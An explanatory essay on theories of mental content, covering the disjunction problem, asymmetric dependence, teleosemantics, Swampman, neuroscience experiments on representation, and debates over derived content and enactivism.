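The disjunction problem has recently come up in machine learning. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as neural networks become larger and more capable, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, and suggested that the networks are converging on a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such agreement shows how networks arrange their inputs, but not what any particular state is about or when it misrepresents something. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more local agreement remained.

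### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to learning, ideal conditions or function. According to *Fodor*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, he thought a characteristic feature of meaning was that a state can mean *cow* even though other things also cause it, which he called *robustness*. His explanation, first published in 1987, was that the other things cause the state only because cows do, and not the other way round.

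Call the internal state COW. In outline, Fodor's theory is that COW means *cow* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. Anything else that causes COW does so only because cows do, and the reverse isn't true.
3. This dependence holds at the present time, whatever the history of the connections.

A horse on a dark night triggers COW in someone because it looks like a cow. If cows didn't trigger COW, such horses wouldn't either. But if the person learned to tell horses from cows in the dark, cows would still trigger COW. The connection with horses therefore depends on the connection with cows, and not the other way round. The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating doesn't mean *food*.

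Cummins argues that the asymmetry comes from comparing two different kinds of change. He uses mice and shrews, but the argument works equally well for cows and horses. Both trigger COW through a cow-like look. If horses stopped looking like cows, cows would still trigger COW, and if a disfiguring disease stopped cows from looking like cows, horses on dark nights would still trigger it. If we instead broke the connection between the cow-like look and COW, neither animal would trigger it. To get Fodor's result, we have to change the look when we ask about horses and break that connection when we ask about cows. Cummins admits that he can't decisively refute a theory that includes such a rule, but he doubts that a rule this contrived could explain why COW means *cow*.

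Asymmetric dependence also seems to give the wrong answer to the distance problem. If a cold coil no longer lowered the thermograph's pen, cold air wouldn't lower it either. But if insulation stopped cold air from cooling the coil, the coil would still lower the pen if something else made it cold. The air's effect on the pen depends on the coil's effect and not the reverse, so by Fodor's test the line is about the coil rather than the air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel argument for the light on the retina. It adds that if a person recognises dogs by many different sights and sounds, there may be no single connection on which all the others depend, and the theory then assigns no meaning.

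Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised further difficulties in 1994. An electrode in the right part of the brain could presumably trigger COW whether or not cows could, which violates the second condition. They also discussed kinds that people can't tell apart, as was once true of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called jade. If either had stopped triggering a person's JADE state, the other would have stopped too, so the dependence runs both ways.

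Several critics have asked why a horse's ability to trigger COW should depend on a cow's ability to do so. COW is some pattern of activity in the brain, and many things could cause that pattern. The obvious answer is that COW means *cow* and the person mistakes the horse for a cow. But that answer is circular, because Fodor needed the dependence to explain why COW means *cow*. Unless there is some other explanation, this objection is more serious than the odd cases about electrodes and minerals.

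Philosophers still disagree about how much of this project has succeeded. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan wrote that, for all she knew, Fodor was still satisfied with his theory. She thought that no version based on information or function picks out contents as specific as those we assume thoughts have.

### Can there be content without information?

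Most researchers who think that information isn't enough still treat it as necessary. Leaving aside hallucination and misrepresentation, Baker and colleagues see little point in saying that a state represents something it carries no information about. Many philosophers add that the state must also have a function, which provides a standard by which it can be wrong.

Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of theories based on function, doesn't require a reliable connection. As Cummins explains her view, a state represents roughly the condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to succeed in the way that has kept them in existence. That condition needn't hold often. Suppose the gardener moves her alarm to a valley where frost comes on only 1 per cent of nights. When the alarm goes off, the probability of frost is now only about 15 per cent. She may still think it worth covering the seedlings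 every time, and the alarm may still mean *frost*, although it is usually false. Scarantino's definition can accommodate this case, because the alarm has raised the probability of frost from 1 to 15 per cent, but Dretske's definition can't.

Cummins imagines a harder case. The children of a tribe must learn to catch mice for a potion, but nobody has seen a mouse for generations, so they practise on shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, wouldn't recognise a mouse if she saw one. Cummins thinks that the internal state shrews trigger in her means *mouse*, and so misrepresents the shrews, even though no mouse has ever triggered it. Someone who defends the information view could reply that she thinks of mice by description, as the animals that work in the potion, and that the parts of this description carry information. Cummins doubts that this reply will work in every case.

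People can also think about unicorns, Vulcan (a planet that doesn't exist) and the number seven, none of which can cause anything in a brain. We might build the thought of a unicorn from thoughts of a horse and a horn, which could get their content from real horses and horns. Defenders of causal theories usually accept that mathematical thoughts get their content in some other way. They claim only that meeting their conditions is one way for a state to get content.

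Angela Mendelovici argues that a state could carry information reliably and still always be wrong. Some philosophers believe that physical objects don't really have colours. If they're right, an experience of red reliably indicates a surface that reflects certain kinds of light, but represents the surface as having a property that nothing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her argument requires only that such a case be possible. If it is, a state's content can't simply be some part of the information it carries, because in that case the experience of red carries no information that anything is red.

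## What makes it possible for an internal state to be wrong?

A simple heating thermostat can contain a strip of two joined metals, like the coil in a thermograph. The thermostat's strip is part of an electrical switch, whereas nothing in a thermograph uses the line its pen draws. When the room cools below the temperature set on the dial, the strip touches a contact, current flows and the boiler comes on.

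Suppose someone leaves a lamp burning just below the thermostat. The strip stays warm while the rest of the room falls to 12 °C, so the boiler stays off. The strip still carries information about the air beside it, but it has failed to do its job of turning on the boiler when the room is cold. A thermometer hanging over the same lamp would also read too high, but its reading doesn't affect the rest of the device, so the error matters only to someone who relies on it.

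Many philosophers explain error by appealing to jobs of this sort. A *function* is what a state or device is for, as fixed by selection, learning or design. On their view, a state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function. Such theories are called *teleosemantics*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. They offer a way out of the disjunction problem. A horse on a dark night may trigger someone's cow-detecting state, but this counts as an error because the state is not for detecting horses.

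### What is a function?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright tried to define the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his formula, on which the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

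Hearts are there because pumping kept our ancestors alive, and the thumping did nothing for them, so by Wright's formula their function is to pump. But the formula has trouble with a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current. The current flows through him because he is holding on, and it keeps him holding on, so by the formula the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. The formula also has trouble with a heart that has stopped pumping. Pumping is no longer a consequence of the heart's being there, so by the formula it is not the heart's function, and the heart can't be failing at it.

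Most defenders of teleosemantics therefore appeal to selection. Karen Neander proposed in 1991 that an organ's function is, roughly, the effect for which natural selection favoured organs of its type in an animal's ancestors. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so a failing heart still has that function and is malfunctioning. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from wings but are not for flying.

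Others define a part's function as what it contributes to the whole system now, regardless of its history. A part that has stopped working contributes nothing, so they need a separate explanation of malfunction. Some say a malfunctioning part is one that behaves in a statistically unusual way. However, Shea (2018) notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that sperm hardly ever fertilise an egg, though that is what they are for.

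### Dretske: indicators with a job

In 1986 Dretske added functions to his theory of information. He now held that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*. In his sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold, given the state and normal background conditions. A state therefore can't indicate something false, but it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, just as a heart can fail to pump.

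An animal's internal states can acquire such functions through learning. Shea gives the example of an animal that has a peanut on its right whenever a light comes on. By chance, it reaches to the right when the light is on, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to reach that way the next time. The internal state that responds to the light has become a cause of reaching to the right because the light indicated a peanut there. In Dretske's term, learning has *recruited* the state. If an experimenter later turns on the light without providing a peanut, the state falsely represents a peanut on the right, and the animal reaches for a peanut that isn't there.

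Dretske also used recruitment to explain how content could affect behaviour. On a particular occasion, the state makes the animal's arm move through its electrical and chemical properties. But it is connected to that movement because of what it indicated during training.

Dretske's strict definition of indication causes a problem here. Learning can give a state the function of indicating a peanut only if the state did indicate one during training, and by his definition that means it never occurred without one. If the experimenter had left out the peanut even once in twenty trials, the state would not have acquired the function, unless we treat the omission as a breakdown in the background conditions. Real learning rarely meets this standard. A looser definition would avoid the problem, but Dretske had argued at length against loosening it.

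He was more concerned about the case of ocean bacteria that can't survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down into mud with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to the surface, where they die. The magnetosomes then seem to have misrepresented the direction of the safe water.

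But we can also say that the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In that case, they worked correctly, and the bacteria died because the field no longer pointed to safety. Natural selection favoured the magnets because they led bacteria away from oxygen, and they did this by following the field, so the history of selection seems to fit both descriptions.

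According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits*, northern species of magnetic bacteria swim towards magnetic north in the laboratory in response to high oxygen levels, so they don't rely on magnetism alone. Researchers also found an unusual species in a pond in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that swims the opposite way.

Dretske answered this problem the same way he answered the distance problem, by saying that an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, and at that point the animal's list of learned signs is complete. In 1988 Dretske dropped learning as a requirement for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour. That left him without an explanation of how innate perceptual states represent distant things.

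### Millikan: what the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan objected that producing a reliable correlation can't be a function of anyone's visual system, because one person's visual system can't ensure that other people's systems respond to red only when something red is present. A properly working visual system does produce states that carry information, but she considers this a side effect, like the thumping of a heart. She instead explains content by the needs of the *consumer*, which is whatever takes in the signal and acts on it.

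Her standard example is the dance a honeybee performs when it returns to the hive after finding nectar. The direction of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and the duration of the waggling with its distance. Other bees watch the dance and fly off accordingly. In Shea's version, two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flights prompted by that dance helped the hive when there was nectar there, so the dance represents nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. If a farmer mows the meadow while the bee is flying home, its dance will be false because the nectar will be gone.

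The bees' flights also needed gravity to stay constant, and every dance also had the function of helping the hive survive. Millikan excludes these facts from a dance's content by asking for the least detailed explanation of why the behaviour specific to that dance succeeded. Similarly, the bacteria's swimming mechanism needs water with little oxygen, and following a magnetic field only helps if the field leads there. On her theory, the bar magnet does make the magnetosomes misrepresent.

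On this theory, a signal can be usually false and still be useful, as with the gardener's alarm in the valley. Suppose that running from a rustle uses 1 unit of a rabbit's energy, while staying put when there is a fox does harm equivalent to losing 100 units. Running is then the better policy whenever the probability of a fox is above 1 in 100, so natural selection would favour a state that makes the rabbit run even if the state were false 19 times out of 20. Baker and colleagues make a similar point when they distinguish a representation's practical value from its value as knowledge.

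Brains are harder to describe this way than beehives. A bee that watches a dance is clearly separate from the bee that performs it, but brain areas send signals forwards, backwards and sideways, and many of them together produce behaviour. Shea doubts that there is a principled way to say which part is the consumer. If a consumer only produces further internal states, it is also hard to say what it would be for it to succeed without already knowing what those states represent.

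Learning poses another problem for theories that rely on evolution. Someone might learn to recognise the song of a loon, a kind of water bird, using a brain mechanism that may have evolved just to find patterns in what we hear. That function doesn't settle whether the new state represents loons, one particular loon or only a pattern of sound. Millikan answers that some learning is itself a kind of selection and can create functions directly. When an animal repeats actions that bring rewards and drops those that don't, its successful actions survive in something like the way successful organs do.

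### Worms, food and cardboard

Karen Neander gave more weight than Millikan to how an animal's senses work. In her theory, a sensory system has the function of producing a particular state in response to a particular thing, and the state represents that thing. Her main example comes from experiments in which the German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of cardboard in front of toads. When a small strip moved lengthwise, like a crawling worm, the toads turned towards it and snapped. When the same strip stood upright and moved sideways, they mostly ignored it. The responses of certain cells in the toad's midbrain followed much the same pattern.

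Neander concluded that these cells represent a small, elongated thing moving in the direction of its length. On Millikan's theory, the cells represent food, because snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when they caught food. If a hungry toad snaps at cardboard, Millikan's theory implies that it has misrepresented the cardboard as food, while Neander's implies that it has represented the shape and movement correctly, even though it gets nothing to eat.

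Neander's account can still allow for error. Ewert found that toads will snap at objects that look nothing like worms, including large ones, after damage to a brain region that normally restrains snapping. In these toads, the cells signal a worm-like shape when none is there.

This disagreement is an example of the *indeterminacy problem*. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls it one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content. A frog's fly-detecting state might represent a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so we can't tell from the frogs' success alone which of these the state represents.

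Experiments can narrow down the options without settling the question. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs that shared only the general shape and movement of worms, which suggests that catching prey depends on detecting those features. But both sides can accept this, since Millikan could say that shape and movement are how the frog recognises food. Baker and colleagues add that the frogs might be using different mechanisms in this unnatural setting.

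Millikan's content better explains why snapping helped toads to survive, while Neander's better explains how they pick out prey and why they fall for cardboard. It is not obvious that a single content must do both. Bergman suggests accepting that some states really have indeterminate content, much as there is no exact number of hairs that makes a man bald. He argues that this need not make human beliefs indeterminate too. An angler, for instance, can tell a lure from a fish and act differently towards each, which is evidence for treating *lure* and *fish* as separate contents. If nothing a toad does depends on the difference between food and worm-like shapes, there may be no such evidence.

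### Shea: a task and a relation to exploit

Shea combines function with information and structure. He starts from the idea that content is supposed to explain how organisms and some machines succeed or fail in dealing with their surroundings. A rat finds food in a maze because it correctly represents where it is and where the food is. Misrepresenting either location can explain why it ends up in a dead end.

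His account requires the system to have a *task function*, which is an outcome it produces in a range of circumstances, partly because of selection, learning, deliberate design or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. The system's internal states must also be related to the world in a way that helps explain how it achieves that outcome. The relation can be a correlation, as when a state reliably occurs near food, or a shared structure, as when relations among brain states match relations among places in the maze. Unlike Millikan, he doesn't need to identify a separate consumer.

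A correlation on its own can't be mistaken, and a shared structure is too easy to find. A task provides a standard of success and picks out which of the many correlations and structures matter. If a rat's internal state correlates with both the food's location and the pattern on the wall behind it, Shea asks which correlation directly explains how the rat gets fed.

Shea requires content to add something to an ordinary causal explanation. In the bacterium, the magnetic field turns the magnet, the magnet turns the bacterium, and the bacterium swims. Saying that the magnet represents safe water adds nothing to this explanation, so he doesn't count the magnet as a representation. A rat, however, can reach the same food from different starting points and by different routes. A list of the muscle movements on each run would leave out what the runs have in common. We can explain what they have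 in common by saying that the rat represents where the food is.

### Swampman and the thermostat

If functions depend on history, something without a history has no functions. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This *Swampman* would walk out of the swamp, greet Davidson's friends and appear to remember their names. But no selection or learning has shaped his brain, so teleosemantics seems to imply that he isn't thinking about anyone. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of its author's colleagues, in which this implication was the most important reason given for rejecting the theory.

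Millikan replies that what we know about people applies to them because they belong to a historical kind, whose members share ancestors and a history of selection, and that Swampman does not belong to it. But we could predict Swampman's behaviour exactly as well as Davidson's, which suggests that the predictions depend on their present states rather than their origins.

Shea instead replies that content explains successful behaviour, and that when Swampman first appears, it isn't clear what would count as success for him. His states have no content yet, but there is nothing for content to explain. Once he starts to eat, avoid traffic and learn from the results, his behaviour helps him survive, and he soon has functions of his own. Shea admits that this reply doesn't save theories that require a long evolutionary history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) takes a similar middle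 position, on which Swampman's states come to have content but content still depends on what causes the underlying structures to persist.

Shea's reply makes the Swampman case less troubling, but the case is still odd. On his account, Swampman's thought that the swamp is cold is not about the swamp for the first few moments, though it can come to be about the swamp without any change in his brain. Shea gives little weight to intuitions about such cases and thinks a theory of content should be judged by how well it explains behaviour.

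A thermostat's strip has the function of switching on the boiler at the right temperature only because its designer wanted it to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of original content can't rest on such functions, because they depend on the designer's thoughts, which already have content. Dretske accepted that instruments get their functions from us, and looked to evolution and learning for states whose functions don't depend on anyone's purposes.

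But a designed device might also acquire functions by learning. Suppose a heating controller tries turning on the boiler at different times each morning and keeps the settings that waste the least fuel. Its designers chose the goal, but trial and error explains why a particular internal state now switches on the boiler at 5:40. Shea holds that both design and learning can establish task functions, and Landau and Keren suggest that his approach could extend to trained neural networks.

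### Information, usability and use

Neuroscientists who want to know what a brain state represents can rarely look up its history. They usually measure activity and compare it with what the animal sees or does. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. The levels differ in how much they require of a state.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | What it helps explain | What it leaves open |
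|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something in the world | What the system is sensitive to | Error, and which of many correlated things the state represents |
| 2. Usability | It carries information relevant to a goal, or in a format the system could use | How the system might perform a task | Whether the system actually uses it |
| 3. Use | It affects later processing or behaviour | How the system does perform the task, and where an error came from | Exact content and format, and states that will only matter later |

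Information can be present in a form that is hard to use. Suppose two brain cells respond to pictures of faces and houses. When the animal sees a face, either both cells fire or neither does, and when it sees a house, exactly one of them fires. Someone who knows the state of both cells can always tell whether the animal saw a face or a house.

Researchers often test for usable information with a *linear decoder*, which multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and reports a face if the total is above zero. Write 1 for a firing cell and 0 for a silent one, w₁ and w₂ for the weights, and b for the constant. To get all four cases right, the decoder needs

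b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 (faces)

w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0 (houses)

Adding the two conditions for faces gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two for houses gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both be true, so no linear decoder can satisfy all four conditions.

A third cell that fires only when the other two both fire provides no new information, since its activity depends entirely on theirs. But adding it lets a decoder with weights of −1, −1 and 2 and a constant of 0.5 get every case right. Baker and colleagues describe much of visual processing in this way. The retina's signals contain information about what an object is. Later stages can't add to that information, but they put it into a form that other parts of the brain can use more easily.

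A linear decoder is only a rough guide to what information a brain can use. Single neurons can do more than add up weighted signals, and a neuron may not be connected to many of the cells that the decoder reads.

Researchers can also begin to explain error at the level of usability. People sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose that sockets and real faces produced the same response in the *fusiform face area*, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. The response would then carry the information "a face or something that looks like one". If we assume that the region's task is to help people recognise each other, its response to a socket is a mistake. But this conclusion depends on which task researchers assign to the region, and they can't determine at this level whether the assignment is right.

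We can trace an error more directly by looking at how the system uses its internal states. If a hand closes on empty air, we can look for the internal state that caused it to move as if an object were there. Baker and colleagues suggest the term *misuse* for errors like those caused by the prism glasses, where the information is there but the rest of the system responds to it wrongly.

Requiring use would be too strict for some purposes. Someone may memorise a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The stored phrase does little until the person learns the language and can use it. Baker and colleagues therefore don't rank the levels from worse to better. In their informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought about representation at a higher level than they could support in their publications, and none said the reverse.

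### Changing the state to see what happens

Researchers can test whether a brain uses a state by changing the state and watching what the animal does. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome did this with rhesus monkeys in 1990. The monkeys watched a field of dots, some moving together in one direction and the rest moving at random. Each monkey then reported the overall direction by looking at one of two lights. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

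The researchers put an electrode into the *middle temporal area*, or MT, a part of the visual cortex where most cells fire strongly for motion in one direction and weakly for the opposite one. Cells that respond most to similar directions lie close together, so a weak current of about 10 microamperes mainly excites cells tuned to the same direction. On about half of the trials, chosen at random, the researchers passed this current while the dots were moving. They then compared the monkeys' answers to the same displays with and without the current.

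The monkeys more often reported motion in the stimulated cells' preferred direction when the current was on. The shift was statistically significant at roughly half of the tested sites, and at nearly all of these it went in the expected direction. The current had much the same effect on the monkeys' choices as adding dots that moved in the preferred direction.

The experiment shows that the monkeys' judgements depended on activity in MT, and that this activity shifted their judgements towards the direction the cells normally responded to. Recordings alone could not have shown this, because cells that merely correlated with motion, without influencing the monkey's decision, would have responded to the dots in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether the cells represent movement in the world or across the retina, because the two went together in this task. We also can't be sure that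 the monkeys saw extra motion, since they could only report a direction.

Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) tested *place cells* in mice. These cells in the hippocampus fire mainly when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, but they also fire at times during sleep. The researchers let a mouse explore an enclosure and found the area where one of its place cells fired. While the mouse slept, a computer detected each time this cell fired and immediately stimulated a reward pathway in the mouse's brain. When the mouse woke and returned to the enclosure, it headed for the area where the cell normally fired and spent more time there than before.

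The sleeping mouse wasn't in that place, so its location didn't cause the cell to fire. Even so, pairing the cell's activity with a reward made the mouse behave as if it had been rewarded there. The researchers reported that mice went directly to the place. If the simpler explanation were true, and a mouse had only come to like whatever happened when the cell fired, we would expect it to wander in by chance and then linger. The direct route suggests that the cell's activity still carried information about the place during sleep, and that other parts of the brain could use it to guide later behaviour.

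Baker and colleagues cite similar evidence about faces from studies in which electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area made people see face-like images, and damage to it impaired face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. But they caution that stimulation often affects a whole region, and that a causal role alone doesn't show what something represents. A stroke could change how a frog catches prey without being about prey. To show that a state represents a worm, researchers need to show that it has the particular effects appropriate to a worm.

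### Are they only causal relays?

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks a state can have a function and a causal role without being a representation. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he distinguishes what gives a state its content from what makes it serve as a representation. A compass needle's dependence on the Earth's magnetic field explains why it points north, but not how it serves as a representation. It does that by informing someone who wants to know the direction.

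There is no such person inside a brain, so a theory has to explain what else could give a state the role of a representation. Ramsey calls this the *job description challenge*. He illustrates it with someone who claims to have found a pump in an organism but can only say that it absorbs a chemical. Absorbing is what a sponge does, so the claim is unsupported. Similarly, a state that one event triggers and that then triggers another may only be what he calls a "mere causal relay".

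According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey argues that many scientists rely on a *receptor notion*, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. They use it to ascribe representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and even the prey-detecting mechanism of the Venus flytrap. But on this notion, the firing pin of a gun, Ramsey's best-known example, would also represent the position of the trigger, because pulling the trigger regularly and reliably moves the pin. Smoke would represent fire, and rust would represent water and oxygen.

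Adding a function doesn't obviously help, because gunmakers designed the firing pin to move when someone pulls the trigger, and the cartridge depends on that movement. Ramsey thinks that Dretske's theory reduces representation to conditions that have nothing distinctively representational about them. Millikan says that a consumer uses the representation, but on his reading she doesn't explain clearly enough what that use involves inside a brain. He prefers theories in which internal states serve as maps or models, because a system can use a map's structure to work out what to do.

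*Representation Re-construed* accepts that it would be absurd to say the firing pin represents the trigger, but questions whether scientists rely on the receptor notion. The monkey experiment offers some support for this reply. Newsome and his colleagues already knew that MT cells responded reliably to motion, but still tested whether the monkeys' decisions depended on those cells. However, Ramsey could answer that a causal relay would pass this test too, since moving the firing pin by hand also makes the gun fire.

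Shea agrees with Ramsey about the gun. The trigger moves the pin and the pin ignites the cartridge, which explains everything the gun does, so saying that its parts have content adds nothing. A simple thermostat would probably fail to qualify as representing for the same reason. The rat is different, on Shea's view, because it reaches the food under many different conditions by using states that correspond to where things are. Whether this fully answers Ramsey depends on whether a state has the job of representing just because treating it as a representation explains behaviour better.

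Ward (2026) proposes that a *directive* state, which specifies what a system should do, is a representation only if the system can separate it from particular behaviours. A firing pin can only set off the cartridge, and a thermostat's strip can only switch the boiler. But a more elaborate heating system might store a target of 20 °C and reach it by running the boiler one day, opening the blinds another and doing nothing on a third. The stored target would seem to meet Ward's condition, because it doesn't always lead to the same action.

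## Does a representation need someone to interpret it?

A heating system can act on its stored target of 20 °C even if nobody in the house knows about it, but a thermograph's line has no effect until someone reads it. Suppose the only operator of a remote weather station puts a fresh sheet on the drum one Monday and dies that night. The clockwork keeps turning for the rest of the week, and the pen's line rises on a warm Tuesday afternoon and falls during a frost on Thursday. Nobody ever sees the sheet. Does the line still represent the air temperature on those days, and could it be wrong?

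The line on the sheet exists only because people built the device. But they finished building it long before Monday, and once it is running, the line depends on the temperature whether or not anyone is alive. The key is the part that most plausibly needs people, because its printed numbers outlast the couple but mean degrees Celsius only by agreement.

Even so, a key might need someone to set it up but not need anyone to use it now. Nobody can read Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, but most of us would say that the clay tablets written in it have a meaning. If content needed a present reader, a chart in an archive would lose its content whenever the archive was empty. It is more reasonable to think that the manufacturer and the couple gave the sheet its content in advance, and that the line can be wrong about Thursday although no one will ever find out. It is harder to say whether all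 content comes from someone in this way.

### Where derived content comes from

John Searle and John Haugeland both held that charts and words have only derived content, while minds have original content. The best argument for this is a regress. The heights on a temperature chart stand for temperatures because the manufacturer decided that they should. But that decision is a thought about heights and temperatures, so it has content too. If the thought also needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thought would need another, and the series would never end. Some states must therefore have content that nobody assigned.

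Searle believed that the biology of the brain produces such states, much as the biology of the stomach produces digestion. Besides original and derived content, he described a third kind of case, in which we only talk *as if* something had a mental state. We may say a dry lawn is thirsty, but nobody thinks the grass wants water. He would have treated a thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold in the same way. Nor did he think biological functions could explain original content. In his view, nature contains causes but no purposes, and we say hearts are *for* pumping because we value survival.

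Haugeland put less weight on biology. He complained that computers "don't give a damn", and looked for original content in beings that have something at stake in getting things right.

The regress argument is persuasive, but it proves less than Searle wanted, because it shows that some states have content that no one assigned to them but doesn't show which states these are. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea can accept the argument and say that the regress ends with the states of bees and rats, which get their content from selection or learning.

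### Dennett's coin detector

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that a principled line separates original from derived content. In his 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" he describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q, and it delivers a drink. If a metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into Q, we say the machine has made a mistake.

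Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight as an American quarter. If the new owners chose this model because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Q would then be an error if an American quarter triggered it. For a while after the move, there may be no fact about which coin Q represents.

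Searle could agree with all of this, since he thought that machines have only the content we give them. Dennett then applies the same reasoning to us. Natural selection shaped our brains for certain jobs, as engineers shaped the coin detector. Dennett imagines a person who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry and protect their frozen body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder could not foresee. On Searle's view, its goals are only derived from those of the frozen person. But if we accept Richard Dawkins's picture of bodies as machines that preserve genes, we are related to our genes roughly as the robot is to that person. Dennett concludes that our content is derived too, and that this does not make it inferior.

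One could reply that the vending machine's content comes from engineers, who already have thoughts about quarters, while ours comes from evolution, which has no thoughts. Millikan could say that content is "original" as long as it does not come from something that already has content. Dennett's argument would then be compatible with original content, but it would still count against the idea that such content is always definite. On his view, no hidden fact about a frog settles whether its state means *fly* or *food*, and human thoughts differ only in degree. Many people find that hard to accept about their own thoughts, because it seems obvious to them which coin they have in mind.

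### Egan's gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan distinguishes two parts of a scientific description of a mechanism. The part she calls *mathematical content* holds regardless of our interests and specifies which mathematical function the mechanism computes. The other part, *cognitive content*, depends on our interests and specifies what the mechanism's states are about in the world.

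One of her examples comes from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Marr described a mechanism that blurs the pattern of light on the retina slightly and then calculates how its brightness changes from point to point. The result changes sign where the brightness is changing most steeply. Suppose the brightness along a row of points is

10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30, 30

If we leave out the blurring, a simple version of the calculation adds each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the value of the point itself. For the five middle points this gives

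2, 6, 0, −6, −2

The results pass from positive to negative at the point with brightness 20, in the middle of the steepest part of the rise.

If the seven numbers were temperatures in a greenhouse at sunrise, the same calculation would find the moment of fastest warming. Egan notes that Marr's mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of an ear, or if light behaved differently. Scientists say the mechanism helps to represent *edges* because they want to explain how we see, and because steep changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects in our surroundings. She calls this description an *intentional gloss*. It helps readers connect the mathematics with seeing, but the explanation itself needs only the mathematics, how the mechanism works and some facts about the environment.

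Her second example is reaching for an object. On one theory, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the target is 30 centimetres to the right and 40 ahead, and the hand is 10 to the right and 25 ahead, the hand must move 20 to the right and 15 ahead. A sailor who knows the positions of a ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port can use the same subtraction to plot a course from the ship to the treasure. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, it can't be what makes one calculation about a hand and the other about a ship.

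Egan invents a visual mechanism called Visua to show how far the gloss depends on its audience. On Earth, its states track edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism tracks shadows, which helps the creatures there see. The author of a textbook for both planets therefore writes that the states represent "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. In terms of physics, this description is as good as "edges", but readers on Earth find it awkward and sales there fall.

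Error is also part of the gloss. When a shadow in dim light triggers a state that scientists describe as representing an edge, the mechanism performs its usual calculation correctly. We say the state misrepresents the shadow only because the calculation did not help with the task of seeing what is where.

The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan and denies that the gloss has any place in science. For him, "representation of an edge" is just a convenient name for a type of internal structure, and it makes no sense to ask what the structure is about. Egan objects that intelligent systems have many kinds of intermediate states, so Chomsky's view would count far too many things as representations. She also thinks that scientists need the gloss to show that their mathematics explains seeing.

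Other critics think Egan concedes too much to representation. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff repeats a charge from his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that she confuses a computational model with the brain it models. Egan denies this. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff accepts computational models of neural systems as legitimate science but finds it problematic to say that those systems literally compute.

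Egan's account suits the sheet in the abandoned station quite well. The link between the coil's temperature and the pen's height is a fact about the instrument, while what we take the line to represent depends on what we want to know. But she assumes that there are scientists and readers who can understand a gloss. If their understanding were also only a gloss, we would have to ask who had supplied it.

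### Minds without content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that the simplest minds have content. They accept that animals respond selectively to their surroundings and that natural selection explains why, but they argue that neither fact gives an animal's internal states content that could be true or false. A state can be reliably connected to something in the world without representing it. If the state also has a function, it can fail to perform it, but a stomach that fails to digest a meal has not misrepresented the meal. On their view, content begins with language and with shared practices in which people correct one another.

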